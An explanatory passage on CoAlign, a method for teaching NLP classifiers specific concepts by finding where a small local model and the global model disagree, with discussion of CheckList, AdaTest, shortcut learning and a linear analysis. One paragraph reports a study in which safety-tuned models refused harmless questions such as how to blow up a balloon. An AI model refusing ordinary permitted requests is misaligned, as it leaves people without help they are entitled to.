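# Specifying Model Behaviour with Local and Global Models, and Whether Neural Networks Are Simpler in Local Regions

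## What problem are local and global models meant to solve?

People who build language software often want to change how a model behaves on one kind of input without changing the rest of its behaviour. One way is to train a local and a global model side by side. The local model is small and learns only from examples of that kind of input. The global model, the one people will use, learns from all the data. A person then looks at inputs on which the two give different answers. Khani and Ribeiro proposed this method, called CoAlign, in *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models* (2023). They based it on the principle that language models behave more simply in local regions than they do overall. Whether that principle is true of neural networks and whether the method is useful are separate but related questions.

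### Classifiers, and why they need correcting

Most models in this line of work are classifiers, which take an input, here a piece of text, and return one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier labels a sentence positive, negative or neutral. A natural language inference classifier takes two sentences and predicts whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is.

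Developers collect correctly labelled examples rather than writing rules by hand, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until the model's labels mostly match. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned something, such as BERT or RoBERTa, two general-purpose language models that researchers widely fine-tuned around 2020. The base data is the original training set, before anyone adds corrections to it.

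A model that scores well on held-out examples can still need correcting. Khani and Ribeiro give three reasons: the training data doesn't cover a company's business rules, the model keeps making a particular error, or training on the data gave it values that its users reject. Motherboard's *Google’s Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017) gives an example of the third, from a service that Google offered to outside developers. When a reporter typed in short sentences about identity, the service rated "I'm Christian" positive, "I'm a Jew" slightly negative, and a sentence about being homosexual negative. Google apologised and promised to correct the case.

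Errors like this can occur even when every training label is correct. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar error in a classifier for toxic comments, which gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the data but only 0.5% of comments overall, and the model had learned the association.

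### What a concept is

Khani and Ribeiro use the word "concept" to mean a kind of input together with the behaviour someone wants on it. Formally, each concept has a probability distribution over texts, and a text belongs to the concept if its probability is above zero. Khani and Ribeiro assume that a user can say whether any given sentence belongs to the concept and what label it should get, but they don't expect the user to be able to write down the distribution.

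The first example is the concept "religion does not connote sentiment". Under this concept, "I'm Muslim" is neutral, and so is the same sentence about any other religion. Naming a religion shouldn't change the sentiment label, though other words in the sentence still can.

Their other example, downward monotonicity, comes from logic. "All cats like tuna" entails "All small cats like tuna", because replacing the term after "all" with a narrower one keeps the sentence true. "Some cats like tuna" does not entail "Some small cats like tuna". The direction can also flip inside a sentence. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* that "Not all new workers joined for a dinner" entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner", which goes from the narrower term to the broader one. Whether an inference is an example of the concept therefore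 depends on sentence structure, and a person writing examples will probably remember "all" and "no" but forget "few", "without" and "if".

To operationalise a concept is to produce labelled examples that fix its boundaries well enough for a model to learn it.

### Why adding examples is not enough

The obvious remedy is to write some examples of the concept, add them to the base data and train again, and sometimes this works. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 non-toxic passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the identity terms, and retrained. They measured the result with AUC, the probability that the model scores a random toxic text above a random non-toxic one. AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on a test set of templated sentences about identity groups and barely changed on ordinary comments (0.960 to 0.959). One likely reason this worked is that the base data already contained many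 toxic comments with the same identity terms, so the model had both toxic and non-toxic examples to learn from.

Suppose a sentiment model labels "I'm Muslim" negative. To fix this, a user writes "I'm Muslim", "Alice practices Islam", "Marco goes to the mosque" and a few dozen similar sentences, labels them all neutral, and fine-tunes the model on them. At least two rules fit all of these examples. One is the intended rule, that stating a religion carries no sentiment. The other is that any sentence about religion is neutral. The second rule is a shortcut, meaning that it fits the training examples but isn't the rule the user intended.

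Several rules can fit the same training examples, and the examples alone give a model no reason to prefer the intended one. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned position and ignored shape. The paper also describes image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail on cows at the beach. An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same coincidences, so it cannot reveal that a model relies on them.

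Overfitting is the opposite failure, in which the model learns too little from the examples. It might fix sentences of the form "I'm Muslim" and go on labelling "My family keeps Ramadan" negative. (Geirhos and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a model that fails even on new examples from the same source as its training data. Khani and Ribeiro mean any failure to get from the examples to the concept.)

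Interference occurs when teaching a model one concept makes it worse on other concepts or on the base data. In the running example, a model that has taken the shortcut labels "I love Islam" neutral because the sentence mentions a religion, even though it is plainly positive. If a second user has already taught the model that "love X" is positive, the first user's correction breaks that concept.

Yanaka and colleagues measured this for monotonicity. BERT, trained on the standard inference dataset MultiNLI, got 82.7% of upward inferences (from narrower to broader) right but only 22.8% of downward ones. This is unsurprising, since they found only 77 downward problems in the whole training set. When they added about 36,000 generated monotonicity examples, most of them downward, downward accuracy rose to 70.3% and upward accuracy fell to 76.0%. On upward cases inside two downward contexts, like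 the "not all" sentence above, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 28.7%. The model seems to have learned which direction was common rather than how to work out the direction from the sentence.

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, find that fine-tuning still teaches newer, instruction-tuned models shortcuts along with the task. The closest modern parallel to "I love Islam" comes from safety training. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned open models to refuse harmful requests, using examples that open with a stock apology and then explain the refusal. One of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, then refused "How do I blow up a balloon?" and complied with 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. When Kim and Kim cut the apology from the training examples and kept the explanation, that rose to 71%, while compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on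 one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. The concept was the same in both runs, but the way the examples were written changed how often the model refused harmless questions.

### CheckList: testing with templates

Before anyone can repair such errors, they have to find them. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a practice from software engineering, where programmers test what a program does without looking at its code. Their tool, CheckList, has the user fill in a grid. The rows are linguistic abilities such as negation, vocabulary or fairness, and the columns are three types of test:

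- A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple sentences with known labels.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the city in an airline complaint, and checks that the label stays put.
- A directional test changes something that should matter, for instance by adding "You are lame." to a tweet, and checks that the sentiment score doesn't go up.

A user can generate hundreds of sentences from a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" by listing some words for each slot.

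Models with high benchmark accuracy failed many of these tests. On Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, BERT and RoBERTa both scored about 91%, above the human benchmark. But RoBERTa failed 78% of the tests in which a modifier changes the question ("Is Mark Wright a photographer?" against "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?"). In the sentiment tests, BERT always labelled sentences like "I am a black woman" negative when the identity word was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight".

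CheckList relies on users to think of what to test, though, and a template covers only the cases that whoever wrote it thought of. CheckList had found very low error rates for a commercial sentiment model on clearly positive sentences. In a later study, testers with a better tool soon found that the model classified "I really liked this place" correctly but labelled "I really like this place" neutral.

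### AdaTest: testing, repairing and testing again

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced that better tool, AdaTest, which uses a large language model to think up tests. AdaTest has two nested loops.

In AdaTest's inner testing loop, the user starts a topic with a handful of tests, each pairing an input with an expectation. For example, the model under test should not classify "I am a black woman" as negative. AdaTest puts about seven tests into a prompt, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, continues the list. AdaTest typically samples 25 to 150 continuations, runs them through the model under test, and sorts them by how badly that model fails. The user reads only the top few, accepts the valid ones and rejects the rest, such as "I am tired of being silenced", which really is negative. The accepted tests go into the next prompt, so the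 suggestions expose increasingly severe failures. Experts found roughly five times as many failures per minute this way as with CheckList.

In the outer debugging loop, the user repairs the model by fine-tuning it on the failed tests, mixed half and half with base data to preserve its performance on the original task. The user then runs the testing loop again.

The second round of testing matters because the first repair tends to overcorrect. Ribeiro and Lundberg had a RoBERTa sentiment model that labelled neutral statements about immigration, such as "I am an undocumented new hire", negative. Fine-tuning it on those statements fixed the errors, but when they tested again, the model labelled nearly everything about immigration neutral, including "I am against all deportations" and "I oppose the Muslim ban". After they fine-tuned it again with these sentences labelled negative, the model got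 both kinds right. Whether opposing a ban should count as negative depends on the use. Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs in NLP systems* explains that the label suits a model that has to detect whether someone is for or against something. The article also says that the model may still be using another shortcut.

To measure repair more broadly, Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned RoBERTa on the question pairs and ran it through the published CheckList suite, counting a topic as failed when the error rate passed 20%. The model failed 22 of 53 topics. They picked six of the worst and repaired each from five starting examples, which took 2.83 rounds and 41.6 tests per topic on average. They then repaired the same topics with 50 template sentences each. In the vast majority of cases, AdaTest's data fixed the topics it was aimed at, and some others, without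 breaking any. The template data often broke other topics, as did AdaTest's data when they stopped after the first round. This suggests that avoiding such damage depends more on retesting than on the variety of GPT-3's sentences.

AdaTest's data also did better than the templates on PAWS, a harder outside test made of question pairs that share most of their words and often differ in meaning. After training on all six topics, accuracy on PAWS rose from 44.4% to 53.8% with AdaTest's data and fell to 32.9% with the templates. Both repairs lowered accuracy on the original validation set by a little under one point.

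"Without breaking any" depends on what the suite tests. After one round on the topic where "more patient" and "less irritable" should match, the model also began to treat "more British" and "less American" as duplicates. No topic in the suite covers that mistake, and somebody using AdaTest found it only by going back to look.

AdaTest never builds a model of the concept. The user's labels go into a prompt, and later into the training data of the model under repair, but no separate component learns from them the right answers within the topic. The user therefore has nothing to check the repaired model against, and has to judge when a topic is done. Ribeiro and Lundberg's criterion was to go on "until finding failures becomes qualitatively difficult". Failures could become hard to find because the model has learned the concept, or only because GPT-3 has run out of new kinds of sentence to suggest.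 Khani and Ribeiro address this with a local model for each concept. They also complain that AdaTest's language model does not adapt to the user's feedback, which seems a little harsh, since the accepted tests do steer the next prompt.

AdaTest also doesn't check whether repairing one topic breaks others. Ribeiro and Lundberg could see which topics broke because they had the CheckList suite, but most teams have nothing like it for their own rules. A team could rerun its old tests, but the model has already trained on them, so it can get those exact sentences right while failing on others that express the same concept. When several people are correcting the same model, someone who adds neutral sentences about religion gets no warning that a colleague's rule that "love X" is positive has stopped working.

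## How does the method work, step by step?

CoAlign uses each concept's local model as a stand-in for the person who owns the concept. This model can easily label thousands of texts, so the person only has to read the few that it and the global model label differently.

### The setup

Khani and Ribeiro assume that every text x has one correct label, f(x). Nobody can write down the function f, and the aim is to train a model f̂ that matches it as often as possible. The base data, D₀, is a sample from a base distribution P₀, for example of movie reviews. The base model, f̂₀, is trained only on this data. Each of k users then brings one concept with its own distribution over texts, labelled P₁ to Pₖ.

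The global model f̂ should do well on all of these, so the quantity to minimise is the average error

(err₀ + err₁ + … + errₖ) / (k + 1),

where errᵢ is the chance that f̂ mislabels a text drawn at random from Pᵢ.

This average weights every distribution equally. With nine concepts, the base data counts for a tenth of the total, even if it has hundreds of thousands of examples and one of the concepts covers a single turn of phrase. That suits a company that cares about its rules, but the error rate its customers would see depends on how often each kind of input occurs. An average can also hide one bad failure. If nine distributions have 1% error and one has 41%, the average is 5%.

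Because there is only one f, the setup excludes literal disagreement, in which two users want different answers to the same input. Khani and Ribeiro say their method can reveal such cases but cannot resolve them.

Users only have to supply a very small number of seed examples and judge the texts they see. They don't have to list everything the concept covers. The method relies on examples being easier to recognise than to recall. For example, a user who forgets "few" or "without" when writing examples of downward monotonicity can probably still label a sentence containing one of them.

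A large language model called the generator writes those sentences by continuing a list of examples from the concept. Khani and Ribeiro used GPT-3 as the generator in their experiments.

### Why add a local model?

In principle, a user could find the model's failures with only a generator, by labelling what it writes, adding the labelled sentences to the prompt and asking for more. Khani and Ribeiro treat this as a random walk through the concept, which will eventually reach the failures if the generator can get from any part of the concept to any other. But if the current model already gets 95% of the concept right, the user has to label about 20 sentences to find each error.

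A toy example in the paper shows how a local model helps. The base data forms two elongated clouds of points, one for each label, and a line separates them. The concept is a small round cloud. The line mislabels only one small patch of it, so a random sample from the concept would seldom land there. Fitting a second line to the round cloud alone takes only a few points. The two lines give different labels in the patch, so a user who checks where they differ finds the errors quickly.

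The patch is the disagreement region, the inputs inside a concept on which the local and global models give different answers. The method depends on the local model being right after only a few examples. For this, Khani and Ribeiro rely on the principle that behaviour is simpler in local regions.

### The loop

Suppose earlier users have already added their concepts and a new user arrives with concept i. The concept's set of examples, Dᵢ, initially contains only the seeds. The procedure, which the paper gives as pseudo-code, runs as follows.

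1. Train the local model f̂ᵢ on Dᵢ. Train the global model f̂ on the base data and the examples of all earlier concepts, but not yet on Dᵢ.
2. Draw some examples from Dᵢ, with probability proportional to the disagreement score |f̂(x) − f̂ᵢ(x)|, and put them in a prompt. The generator writes new texts in the same vein.
3. Run both models on the new texts and select a batch of b of them, again with probability proportional to the score.
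4. Show the batch to the user, who rejects any text that falls outside the concept and labels the rest. The labelled texts join Dᵢ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have run L times.
6. Update both models, the local one on Dᵢ and the global one on the base data and every concept's examples, now including Dᵢ.
7. If the round added anything to Dᵢ, start another round at step 2. Otherwise stop and output Dᵢ.

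In step 6, Khani and Ribeiro fine-tune the models from the last saved version instead of training them from scratch, so that the user isn't kept waiting.

#### Why a label from the disagreement region is useful

If the two models give different labels to the same text, at least one is wrong, because f allows only one answer. Both can be wrong if there are three or more possible labels. The user's label helps fix whichever model is wrong, so nobody has to know beforehand which one it is. The label gives the global model a correction for its next update if that model was wrong, and makes the local model a better stand-in for f if the local model was wrong.

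An earlier paper, *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011), describes similar reasoning in an algorithm called Co-Testing, which trains two or more models on the same few labelled examples but gives each a different set of features, or "view". It then looks for unlabelled examples where the models' predictions conflict, asks the user to label one, and repeats. In CoAlign, the two models receive the same text but were trained on different data. CoAlign also doesn't need a stock of unlabelled examples, because the generator writes them.

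AdaTest's score depended on each test's expectation, which may be wrong for a new sentence. A disagreement score needs no expectation because the local model gives a provisional answer for any sentence. If that answer is wrong, the user's label corrects the local model, whereas in AdaTest the user could only discard the suggestion or change its expectation.

#### How the score steers the generator

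The score determines what the generator imitates in step 2 and what the user reads in step 3. Both models stay fixed while steps 2 to 4 repeat, so a sentence that the user has just labelled keeps the high score that got it selected. It is therefore likely to appear in the next prompt, and the generator writes more sentences like it. The search moves towards the places where the models differ, and the update in step 6 then removes some of those differences.

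When the prompt contains more examples (a larger m), the generator's outputs stay closer to the concept and the user rejects fewer of them, but the outputs are less varied. Khani and Ribeiro don't say what value of m they used. Ribeiro and Lundberg found that the seven examples AdaTest uses were enough to steer GPT-3 without creating patterns so strong that its output lost variety. They also put the highest-scoring tests last, because later items in a prompt have more effect on what GPT-3 writes.

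#### Rejected texts and agreed texts

When a user rejects a text, the pseudo-code discards it without training either model on the rejection or passing it to the generator. This matters because the local model was trained only on the concept and can easily be wrong outside it. A text that strays from the concept may well get a high disagreement score for that reason alone, so the score will tend to select stray texts to show the user. Keeping m high is the method's main protection against this.

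Sometimes both models give the same wrong answer, which Khani and Ribeiro call false agreement. Disagreement scores can't detect these errors, so the method also shows the user some texts on which the models agree, often at first and less often as confidence in the local model grows. The paper gives no schedule for this, and the pseudo-code omits the step.

### One round with invented numbers

The sentences and numbers in the following example round are invented, and so is the exact form of the score, which the paper doesn't define for labels. Each model gives a probability to each of the three labels, and the score is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. It ranges from 0, when the probabilities match exactly, to 1.

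A user wants to teach a sentiment model that religion does not connote sentiment, and starts with four seeds. "Dana is Hindu", "Omar fasts during Ramadan" and "Ruth keeps kosher" are neutral, and "The priest was rude to us" is negative. The global model tends to classify Muslim practices as negative, so the seeds score 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The sentence about Omar therefore has a 60% chance of being picked first for the prompt. With m = 2, suppose the method picks the sentences about Omar and Ruth. The generator then writes six more sentences.

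| New sentence | Local model | Global model | Score | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our rabbi is wonderful | neutral | positive | 0.80 | positive |
| The soup was cold | neutral | negative | 0.75 | outside the concept |
| Yusuf prays five times a day | neutral | negative | 0.70 | neutral |
| Leila wears a headscarf | neutral | neutral | 0.35 | neutral |
| Tom was baptised in May | neutral | neutral | 0.05 | neutral |
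| The sermon put everyone to sleep | neutral | neutral | 0.05 | negative |

For the sentence about Yusuf, the local model assigns probabilities of 5% to negative, 90% to neutral and 5% to positive, while the global model assigns 70%, 20% and 10%. The differences are 65, 70 and 5 points, and half their sum is 70 points, or 0.70.

With b = 3, the most likely batch is the first three rows. The user labels the rabbi sentence positive, which corrects the local model. That model had learned something close to the shortcut "any sentence about religion is neutral", because three of its four seeds were neutral and none was positive. The user then rejects the soup sentence and labels the sentence about Yusuf neutral, which corrects the global model. Dᵢ now has six examples instead of four, including one that praises someone religious and one about Muslim prayer, and both models update before the next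 round.

The sentence about Leila gets a moderate score even though both models label it correctly, because the global model gives the correct label a probability of only 55%. Since the score uses probabilities, the user will have to label some texts like this, where the label raises one model's confidence but corrects neither model's prediction.

The sermon sentence is a false agreement. It has about a 2% chance of being picked first for the batch, so the user would probably see it only if it came up among the agreed texts.

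### When does the loop stop?

In the prose, the loop stops when the two models agree on every text the generator wrote in a round, provided the round was large enough. This is more workable than the rule in the pseudo-code, where the loop stops after a round that adds nothing to Dᵢ. Taken literally, that rule can't be quite right. A user who accepts a text adds it to Dᵢ whether or not the models disagreed about it, so as long as each batch includes some texts the models agree on, Dᵢ will keep growing and the loop will never end.

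The sample size needed depends on how small a disagreement region we want to detect. Suppose each text is drawn independently from the generator and has probability p of falling in the region. The chance that all n texts miss the region is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, this chance is about 60% for 50 texts and about 5% for 300.

| Share of texts in the disagreement region | Missed by 50 texts | Missed by 300 texts | Missed by 3,000 texts |
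|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 60.5% | 4.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 74.1% | 5.0% |

As a rule of thumb, after n texts without a disagreement, one can be 95% confident that the region takes up less than 3/n of what the generator writes. After a round of 50 texts with no disagreement, the region could still take up to about 6%.

The user doesn't have to read all 300 texts, though, because the models can score far more texts than anyone reads. A few prompts with as many continuations as AdaTest drew would produce 300. In one of Khani and Ribeiro's experiments, each round added only ten labelled examples, and ten texts would miss a 1% region nine times in ten. Khani and Ribeiro give the size of a round as b × L, the number of texts that reach the user, but they don't say how many texts the models score to find them, and the strength of the stopping rule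 depends on that number.

The draws also aren't independent. Texts from the same prompt resemble one another, so 300 of them may amount to far fewer distinct tries. (Ribeiro and Lundberg had GPT-3 write one item at a time because items in a long list tended to converge on a single theme.) Steering counteracts this by making the generator more likely to hit the region than a blind draw would be. But it probably helps least in the last rounds, when it matters most. By then, both models have trained on every example in Dᵢ and should agree on nearly all of them, which leaves little difference in score to steer by.

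A clean round also shows only that the two models agree on the kind of texts the generator writes. Both models could still be wrong about those texts.

### Checking the earlier concepts

A new concept can interfere with those that other users finished earlier. Khani and Ribeiro check for this by rerunning the loop for each earlier concept, comparing the new global model with that concept's existing local model. If the two still agree, nobody has to do anything. If a new disagreement region has appeared, the software prompts for labels.

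Suppose learning the religion concept has damaged the global model's earlier "love X" concept, so it labels "I love Islam" neutral. The "love X" local model has never trained on the religion examples, so it still labels the sentence positive. The loop finds the disagreement, someone confirms that the sentence is positive, and the labelled sentence joins the "love X" examples. At the next update, the global model trains on both concepts, including this example, which shows where one stops and the other applies.

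It isn't entirely clear who that someone is. The main text makes the person adding the new concept responsible for making sure nothing else breaks, but a diagram in the appendix shows the software prompting the owner of the damaged concept to add data. The second arrangement seems safer, since the owner knows what the concept was meant to cover, but it requires owners to stay available long after they have finished.

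Adding a concept when k are already in place takes k checks, so building up to 10 concepts one at a time takes 45 checks and building up to 100 takes 4,950. Most of that is machine time. But repairing one concept changes the global model again and can damage another, as Khani and Ribeiro acknowledge in their appendix, so a single pass through the earlier concepts may not be enough. They bound the number of repairs only for a simplified linear model.

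Khani and Ribeiro compare this process to regression testing in software, where engineers rerun a program's old tests after changing it to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. The comparison is a good one, but the tests differ. A software test is usually a fixed input with a known answer, and fixed inputs lose their value once a model has trained on them, as old AdaTest tests do. A local model can answer for any text in its concept, so the generator can write new test inputs each time, but the answers are less reliable. A failed check may mean that the local model is wrong and the global model has improved, so a person has to decide which model is right. A pass is also weaker evidence than in software, since it rests on a sample of texts and carries the same risk of missing a small region.

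#### The base model as one more user

The global model must also keep performing well on the base data, which is often too large to train on in full at every update. Khani and Ribeiro therefore treat the base model f̂₀ as another user's local model, with P₀ as its concept. At each update, they train the global model on the examples in D₀ where it disagrees most with f̂₀. No one has to label these examples because the base data already has labels. AdaTest also used base data in its repairs, but did not target examples this way.

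This should undo damage efficiently, because any damage would show up in the examples where the global model has changed its answer. If the change was an improvement, training on the correct label does no harm.

The method assumes that the labels in the base data are correct, which fails when the data contains values that users reject. Suppose the base data includes short sentences about being Muslim that annotators marked negative. A user teaches the model that these are neutral, and the global model changes its answer. The global model and f̂₀ now disagree most on those sentences, so the next update brings them back with their old labels and pulls the model towards the behaviour the user was trying to remove. The formal setup rules this out by assuming one f for everybody, including the base data. In practice, someone would have to find the bad labels and correct or delete them first, and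 the method has no step for that.

### What the paper doesn't specify

The paper doesn't specify everything needed to rebuild CoAlign, including the form of the score. The expression |f̂(x) − f̂ᵢ(x)| has an obvious meaning for numbers but not for labels like "positive" and "neutral". The simplest reading gives a text 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. But if the global model already got all of the seeds right, every seed would score 0, and the loop would fail at the start because step 2 would have no basis for choosing among them. The global model did get all of the seeds right for one user in Khani and Ribeiro's pilot study, and the first round still found disagreements. So either the score uses probabilities, as in the invented example, or the software picks at random when all the scores are zero.

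The paper also omits the values of m and L used in the experiments with the generator, and the number of base examples in each update. According to a caption, the selected batch is diverse, but nothing in the pseudo-code ensures this. AdaTest's prompt selection does promote diversity, by adding random noise to the scores, skipping over a test a quarter of the time, and marking down any test that resembles one already in the prompt. Khani and Ribeiro thank Scott Lundberg for help with the AdaTest code, so they may well have kept its settings. They promised to release their own code and data on GitHub, but the repository doesn't appear to be public.

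The paper's most important omission is that it never says what the local models were, though it names the global models as versions of BERT and RoBERTa. One diagram draws a local model as a straight line, and the text describes local models as fast and light on compute, which suggests something small, perhaps a simple classifier on top of a language model's internal representation of the text. They could also have been copies of the same large network, fine-tuned on fewer examples. If they were simple classifiers, the method's success would be some evidence that a simple function is enough inside a concept. If they were fine-tuned copies, it would show only that a large network can learn a narrow task from a few examples, which says little about whether the network's behaviour there is simple.

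## Why should disagreement reveal the gaps, and when does it miss them?

CoAlign's users mostly label texts on which the local and global models differ, so the method works only if the errors are in those texts. Khani and Ribeiro support this assumption by analysing a simple case in which both models are linear regressions, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add the results. They work out when the two regressions differ and how many labels it takes to make them agree. In the same setting, one can easily construct an error that the method never finds.

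### A linear example

Each input x is a list of numbers, its features, and the correct output is a weighted sum of them, y = θ*·x, with the same true weights θ* for every input. The labels contain no mistakes. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. Khani and Ribeiro assume that each model learns the set with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, finds this solution in linear regression if all the weights start at zero.

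The smallest-norm solution puts no weight on anything the examples don't require. To describe what a concept's examples cover, the paper uses three subspaces, or sets of directions in which inputs can vary:

- The observed subspace contains every direction that one can build by scaling and adding the concept's training inputs.
- The unobserved subspace contains the directions in which the concept's inputs do vary but which its training examples haven't covered.
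- The invariant subspace contains the directions in which the concept's inputs never vary.

In the paper's example, inputs have three features, and the concept contains those whose first two are equal. The user has given one example, (1, 1, 0), with label 2, so the observed direction is (1, 1, 0). The unobserved direction is (0, 0, 1), because the third feature can vary within the concept but is 0 in the only example. The invariant direction is (1, −1, 0), because the first two features are always equal within the concept. The first two weights must add up to 2 to fit the label, and the sum of squared weights is smallest when they are equal, so the local model is (1, 1, 0).

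The base data also has one example, (0, 1, 1), with label 2. The global model has to fit both examples. Its weights are a combination of the two inputs, a·(1, 1, 0) + b·(0, 1, 1), and fitting the labels requires 2a + b = 2 and a + 2b = 2. This gives a = b = 2/3, so the global model is (2/3, 4/3, 2/3).

Both models get the user's example right, but on (0, 0, 1) the local model predicts 0 and the global model predicts 2/3. The difference comes from the base example, whose label could be due to the second feature, the third or both. The smallest-norm solution puts some weight on each. The method asks the user to label (0, 0, 1).

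| Situation | Local model | Global model | Predictions on (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the user answers | (1, 1, 0) | (2/3, 4/3, 2/3) | 0 and 2/3 |
| The user answers 0 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 0 and 0 |
| The user answers 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 and 1 |

If the answer is 0, the local model was right and the label corrects the global model. If the answer is 1, both models were wrong, and the label corrects both. (Not every point in a subspace corresponds to a possible text, so in practice the generator has to find one that varies in the third feature. The input (1, 1, 1) would do just as well, since the models predict 2 and 8/3 for it.)

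The example also shows how a local model can be right everywhere inside its concept and still have the wrong weights. If the user answers 0, the three labels fix the true weights at (0, 2, 0), so the local model's first two weights are wrong. Inside the concept the first two features are equal, so the two errors cancel and every prediction is right. On (1, 0, 0), which is outside the concept, the local model predicts 1 but the correct answer is 0.

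### How many labels does it take?

Proposition 1 in the paper gives a maximum for the number of disagreements that the user has to settle while teaching one concept. If U is the concept's unobserved subspace and B is the observed subspace of the base data, the maximum is

dim( proj_B( U ∩ (U ∩ B)^⊥ ) ).

To bound the number of labels needed, we start with the directions that the concept's examples haven't covered, leave out any that the base data has covered, and project the rest onto the base data's directions. The bound is the number of independent directions that result. A direction perpendicular to the base data needs no label, because nothing in the base data pulls the global model's prediction away from zero there. In the example, the uncovered direction U is (0, 0, 1) and the base data's direction B is (0, 1, 1). They are neither parallel nor perpendicular, so the bound is one label,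 and one label was enough.

The proposition assumes that θ* has no component in the concept's unobserved directions, which means that the local model is already correct everywhere inside its concept and only the global model still has to learn. If the user answers 1 in the example, this assumption is false, although one label still happens to be enough.

As stated, the bound can also be too low. Suppose every input has a fourth feature, which varies within the concept, is zero in both training examples and has a true weight of 0. The bound is still one. If the generator first suggests (0, 0, 1, 1), which varies in both uncovered features, the local model predicts 0, the global model predicts 2/3, and the user answers 0. The smallest-norm global model is then (1/2, 3/2, 1/2, −1/2), which still differs from the local model on (0, 0, 1, 0), so the user has to give a second label. The proof shows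 that each query must overlap with the base data's directions, but two independent queries can overlap with the same direction. The bound holds if each query maximises the disagreement among inputs of the same size. Otherwise the safe maximum is the number of unobserved directions, which is two here.

Proposition 2 covers interference among k concepts. It bounds the number of times that users have to add data to repair their concepts by

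Σᵢ dim( proj_S₋ᵢ( Uᵢ ∩ (Uᵢ ∩ O)^⊥ ) ),

where Uᵢ is the unobserved subspace of concept i, O contains everything that anybody's examples have covered, and S₋ᵢ contains every direction in which the base data or the other concepts can vary. It uses the other concepts' whole subspaces because repairing one of them adds examples, which can pull the global model in new directions. A concept adds nothing to the sum if examples already cover all of its directions, as they do in the three-feature example once the user has labelled (0, 0, 1).

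Proposition 2 assumes that every user's local model is already right, and its proof has the same gap. It does establish that repairs must eventually stop in this setting, but it gives little idea of how many to expect in practice. RoBERTa-Large, for example, represents a text by 1,024 numbers, and a few dozen examples can cover only a few dozen directions in that space.

This analysis doesn't test whether behaviour is simpler in local regions. Khani and Ribeiro motivate local models by pointing out that simple functions can approximate complex ones in a small neighbourhood, as a tangent line approximates a curve. In their linear analysis, though, the correct function is one weighted sum for all inputs, so it is no simpler inside a concept than overall. The local model does better only because it has fewer examples to fit. It never saw the base example, which makes the global model put some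 weight on the third feature. Ignoring such directions helps if they are irrelevant and hurts if they aren't.

### False agreement

Now suppose the fourth feature's true weight is 3 instead of 0. It might count a rare word such as "soporific", which appears in neither the base data nor the user's examples but makes a sentence about a sermon clearly negative. The smallest-norm solution gives this feature a weight of 0 in both models. Both therefore predict 0 on (0, 0, 0, 1), where the correct answer is 3, and the disagreement score is 0.

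Suppose the user then settles the third feature by labelling (0, 0, 1, 0) as 0. The local model is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the global model is (0, 2, 0, 0). Any input in the concept has the form (t, t, s, r), and both models predict 2t for it. Because they agree on the whole concept, the loop stops without another query. But the correct answer is 2t + 3r, so both models are wrong whenever r is non-zero. Proposition 1 rules this case out by assumption.

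The user could find the error by luck. If the first query had been (0, 0, 1, 1), the models would have disagreed because of the third feature, and the user would have answered 3. That answer shows that something is missing, and one more label, on the third feature alone, would correct both models. Queries that vary several features at once can therefore take more labels to resolve, but they can reveal features that neither model responds to. This probably helps CoAlign, since sentences written by a large language model seldom differ in only one respect. But it works only while the models still disagree about something else in the same sentence.

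As its other protection, the method occasionally shows the user a text on which the models agree. This is ordinary random sampling, and it takes the effort that the local model was meant to save. If the models are wrong on 2% of the texts they agree on, a user needs to read about 150 of those texts to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. And if confidence in the local model comes from seeing the two models agree, agreement on wrong answers will raise it too, so these checks will become rarer while the error remains.

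### Older theory about learning from disagreement

Researchers have used disagreement between models to choose training examples since at least the early 1990s. Some of their methods come with guarantees, which depend on how one chooses the models to compare.

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) draws several rules at random from the version space, the set of all rules that fit the examples so far. It then looks for an input on which half of these rules give one answer and half give the other, and asks for its label. Either answer eliminates a large part of the version space. In the paper's simplest case, one player picks a number between 0 and 1 and the other asks whether it is above or below various points. After ten random questions, a guess drawn at random from the remaining interval has an average error of about 5.6%. After ten questions that each halve the interval,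 the average error is about 0.03%. A committee of rules approximates this halving in problems where nobody can compute the midpoint.

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, proved that a committee of two can be enough. Their algorithm reads a stream of random unlabelled inputs, draws two rules from the version space for each, and asks for a label only if the rules differ. It stops after enough inputs in a row without a difference. The required number is

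(1/ε) · ln( π²(n + 1)² / 3δ ),

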